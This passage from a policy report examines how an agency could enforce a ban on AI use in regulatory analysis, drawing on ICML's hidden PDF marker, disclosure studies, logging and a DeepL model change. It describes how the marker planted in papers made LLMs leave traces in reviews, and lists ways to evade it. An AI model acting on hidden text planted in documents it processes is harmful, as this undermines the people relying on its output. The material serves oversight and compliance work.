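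A detector also can't be used to determine whose reasoning a document contains. A person supplied the main points of the expanded reviews, yet Pangram almost always labeled those reviews "AI" rather than "Mixed". And when an LLM picks which comments the analyst reads, that leaves no AI writing to detect.

### ICML's hidden marker

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the machine learning conference enforced the stricter of its two reviewing policies. They put a hidden marker in the PDF of every submitted paper rather than relying on general detectors. A person reading the paper wouldn't notice the marker, but an LLM that processed the file would usually leave a recognisable trace in any review it wrote.

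The organisers found traces in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. They deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. Of the reviewers who broke the rule, 398 were reviewing in return for having papers considered, and the organisers rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

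The evidence against each reviewer was strong, and a much better basis for discipline than a detector's label. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag even one of the reviews under the strict policy, and a person checked every flag. All of the accused reviewers had accepted the ban, so none could claim not to have known about it.

But the marker catches only careless reviewers, mainly those who give the whole paper to an LLM and copy out the answer. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, it worked more than 80% of the time for most models. Reviewers could also have avoided it, because the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many others broke the rule. Among the uses the marker can't reliably reveal are these:

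- A reviewer asks an LLM about the paper and writes the review in her own words.
- She gives the LLM only her own notes or draft, without the paper.
- She rewrites the LLM's text until the trace has gone.
- She reads an AI answer above her search results.

Each of these has an equivalent in regulatory analysis, and the first is probably the most important there. An agency would also face other problems if it copied the method. Public comments are part of the official record, and an agency that secretly altered them would have a hard time defending itself in court. A blind analyst's screen reader might also read the marker aloud.

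### What outsiders can find out

People outside the agency find it even harder to check compliance. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that a company or campaign group can't challenge a rule for improper use of AI unless it knows that the agency used AI. Agencies don't admit to using it in particular rules, and readers can't reliably recognise AI-generated text. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises her argument. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their work properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. Dooling thinks this was perhaps acceptable when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules, but that AI has made that assumption unsafe.

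The NEH case supports her argument, because ChatGPT's role became known only through the lawsuit. The scholars who sued had lost grants, so they had a reason to go to court whether or not they knew about ChatGPT. Someone who only suspects that an LLM drafted a preamble may never get a lawsuit far enough to find out.

An exclusion rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the agency announces that it bars AI from the analysis but keeps no records, the public can't check whether it followed the rule. The announcement could even make a court more likely to presume that the work was proper.

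### Why people don't disclose AI use

Asking staff to report what they used would be the simplest remedy, but scientific journals have tried this with poor results. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of those policies required disclosure, yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed the use of AI for writing.

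The share rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but statistical signs of AI writing were about 40 times as common as disclosures. AI writing also grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

These figures probably exaggerate the dishonesty. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed anything that authors disclosed in a cover letter. They didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some of the papers may be older than the duty to disclose. Their estimate of AI writing also doesn't distinguish sentences that AI polished from sentences it invented. He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure how much AI use they have to report, or may fear that editors will think less of their work. These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because He and Bu didn't ask any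 authors.

Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers about disclosing their use of AI. Sixteen disclosed it only if the client asked, and just five always raised it themselves. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought AI was so ordinary that mentioning it would be awkward, like telling your boss which program you use for email, rather than because they feared the client's reaction. In a survey, nearly two-thirds of freelancers also believed that clients could usually recognise AI work, but the clients were much less sure.

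A ban gave freelancers another reason not to disclose AI use. Clients who had banned AI expected freelancers to tell them if they broke the ban, but the freelancers often thought that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. Although agency staff have more secure jobs, an analyst who realises that her new search tool contains an LLM faces much the same choice about whether to report it.

The agency could make it easier for people to be honest by asking everyone the same specific questions, so that nobody has to raise the subject. It could also promise not to discipline anyone who reports an accidental breach within, say, five working days. The model clause already protects people who ask first, and this promise would give some protection to those who realize too late that they broke the rule. The agency could still redo the affected work.

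### Building a record

Since neither the finished text nor voluntary disclosure is reliable, the agency has to collect evidence while the work is going on. It can do this in five steps. The costs below are rough guesses for a team of 30 analysts:

| Step | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool register | Which uses the agency had approved, and when | That staff used nothing else | Two or three weeks to set up, then a day or two a month |
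| Switching off embedded features | That a feature was unavailable on the agency's computers | That nobody used it on another device | A few days, then a check after each update |
| Logs | What someone asked a tool to do, and what it returned | What she did with the answer | Storage, security and some loss of privacy |
| Signed statements | That she knew the rule and said she had followed it | That the statement is true | A few minutes per person |
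| Spot checks | That she can explain where a finding came from | That no AI helped her find it | About half a day each |

The register comes first because the other steps depend on it. Someone in the technology office checks the supplier's documents for every tool analysts use and gives each feature its own entry, even when several belong to the same program.

The technology office should do more than ask each team what it uses. According to CalMatters (2025), when California surveyed nearly 200 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, none reported having any, although the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit more crimes. The next inventory, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026), listed six in use. One system in that report, COMPAS, had been giving prisoners risk scores for at least a decade,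 according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Six more agencies reported systems, then withdrew the entries after deciding that the legal definition didn't apply. They may have been right, but it would be safer to have someone outside the team decide.

Next, the agency switches off the features that nobody may use. This is practical for a large organisation. CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers' tablets over data security concerns* reports that in February 2026 the Parliament disabled built-in AI tools, such as writing assistants, on its members' tablets. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* says the change also covered laptops and other official devices, and that the Parliament's technical staff couldn't guarantee where the data would end up.

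The Parliament wanted to protect confidentiality, but the same settings would also protect independence. However, some features can't be switched off centrally, and an agency that switches off everything may block a program that a colleague with a disability needs. The technology office should test the settings on an ordinary analyst's computer, because hiding a button doesn't always turn off the feature behind it.

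Logs cover the remaining tools. A useful entry includes the date, the tool and its version, the request, and the reply. For a ranked search, it should also include the results, since the same search may return different ones later. For editing, the simplest log is a copy of the draft saved before the analyst ran the tool. A program can then mark every changed word, and a colleague can check for changes in meaning, such as "may" becoming "must".

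Logs could also help the agency in court. Skerry quotes an argument that judges may require an agency to explain how it prompted an AI tool and how its staff checked the answers. A log can record both if staff enter their checks, but it can't record why the model answered as it did. According to Government Executive, Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, told a panel that this "black box" could trouble a court reviewing the agency's reasoning. The problem matters less under an exclusion rule, where the main question is whether the analyst used the tool for a barred task.

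The disadvantage is that logs record what people do as well as which tools they use. If 30 analysts each make 40 requests a day for 220 days, the agency collects 264,000 entries a year, some containing confidential material. Staff may reasonably object if their supervisor can read every search they make. The agency could let only the deciding official's office open the logs, require a reason each time, and, if records law allows, delete them once the period for challenging the regulation has passed.

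The signed statement should cover how the analyst worked, and not just whether she approves of the result. Dooling, in her essay for Notice & Comment, criticises the idea that officials can make outside work acceptable by signing off on it. Under an exclusion rule, "I have reviewed this analysis and take responsibility for it" would be true even if an LLM had written every word. Better questions would be:

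- Did any software choose, rank or summarise material for you? Which software, and what material?
- Did you rely on a translation or transcript? Who checked the passages you used?
- Did you accept suggestions for wording beyond single corrections?
- Did you use any tool outside the agency's computers?

These questions may remind an honest person of AI use she had forgotten, and anyone trying to hide it would have to tell a specific lie. The agency still needs to check some of the answers, because ICML's 506 reviewers had also given their word and broke it.

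For a spot check, a colleague picks a section at random and asks the analyst to show how she reached one of its findings. She might produce her search terms, her notes on the studies and an early version of the spreadsheet. The colleague also looks up the references. Saha and colleagues note that conferences usually act against an author only when they have evidence that anyone can verify, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Even a false citation isn't conclusive, because the analyst may have copied it from a company's comment.

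A small sample can easily miss a breach. Suppose the analysis has 40 sections, four of them involve barred AI assistance, and the colleague checks eight. The chance that she picks at least one of the four is:

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.61

If she recognises only half of the breaches she looks at, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 35%. She could improve that chance by choosing some sections because they matter most or because a log entry looks odd. A detector might also help, as long as its label is used only to start a conversation. ICLR, a third AI conference, used detection software this way to select reviews for its senior staff to look at more closely.

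These checks will not catch an analyst who reads an AI summary on her own phone, takes no notes and lies about it. But the records can show that most of the analysis came from documented human work, which is more than a court or the public can learn from the finished text.

### When an update changes the tool

Even honest staff who keep perfect records can break a rule if an update adds AI to an approved tool. This can happen overnight without action by anyone at the agency, and the tool's name and button can stay the same.

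This happened to users of DeepL, a German translation service. In July 2024 the company offered paying customers a new LLM that they had to select, according to Gilbane's *DeepL launches LLM focused on translation quality and performance* (2024). The older "Classic" model ran on what DeepL calls its classic neural network architecture. Classic remained the default until 2026 for text that customers' own programs sent to DeepL.

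According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset* (2026), the company then moved those default requests to its newer LLM between 27 May and 15 June. Customers didn't have to change anything, and DeepL didn't notify them because it regarded the change as an upgrade. It couldn't say which day a particular customer would switch. It planned to remove the menu for choosing a model from its website on 30 June.

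In a hypothetical case, the agency's own software sends passages from Korean reports to DeepL using the default settings. In January the technology office checked the service, found that it used a specialised neural model, and approved it under a ban on LLMs. By 16 June all the agency's requests had switched to an LLM, so every translation broke the ban. For the three weeks before that, the agency could not tell which translations broke it unless DeepL said when the requests had switched.

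This change affects the other definitions less. The broader bans already covered the Classic model, while a function-based definition and the model clause apply equally to both models.

DeepL says people preferred the new model's translations in blind tests it ran in April. If so, the update made the analyst's evidence more accurate but her work non-compliant. A drafter who doesn't find this result sensible should reconsider whether the type of model matters for the rule's purpose.

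The agency can't count on announcements of model changes, since DeepL reserves the right to "quietly change" which model handles a request if it thinks customers will benefit. DeepL's *Understanding model types* says that if a customer's software specifies a model type, DeepL's reply includes the type used. Software that leaves the choice at the default apparently gets no such record. The agency could therefore specify the type in every request and log the type DeepL reports. It should also ask for advance notice of model changes in its contracts, though a small agency may not have the bargaining power to get it.

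A regular test would reveal some unannounced changes to a tool. Each month, the technology office could run the same 50 sentences through a translation tool, including several with "must", "may" and an unstated subject, and compare the results with last month's. It could test a grammar checker or a search engine in the same way. If many results change, the supplier has probably changed something. A few differences prove little, because some models give varying answers to identical requests. This kind of test can't show for certain whether a tool contains an LLM.

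DeepL upgraded its newer model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, and planned another upgrade for June, so an annual review would be too slow. The agency should look at a register entry again when any of the following happens:

- The supplier announces a new model, or a choice of model disappears from the settings.
- An update adds a feature or turns one on.
- The monthly test gives clearly different results.
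- The supplier starts processing text somewhere else or buys its model from another company.
- Two people ask the deciding official about the same feature.
- The agency starts work on a new rule about AI.
- Six months have passed since the last review.

Usually the agency will only have to correct the register, which it can do the same day. The register should keep the old entry with its dates, so that anyone can see which uses the agency permitted when the analyst did the work. If she didn't know that the entry she relied on was outdated, she shouldn't face discipline, but the deciding official should determine whether someone has to recheck the work.

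The definition itself should change less often, because staff need time to learn it. The agency should reconsider it if there is a change to a law whose wording it borrowed, as happened in New York, or if a new kind of tool doesn't fit the wording. For example, a writing program might only ask the analyst questions and never suggest text. But a question like "Have you considered exempting small developers?" gives her an option she may not have thought of. The model clause bars tools that "suggest" an option, so it probably covers this one, though an analyst could in good faith read it the other way. The drafters can add the case to their test set and reword the clause only if their colleagues disagree on the answer.
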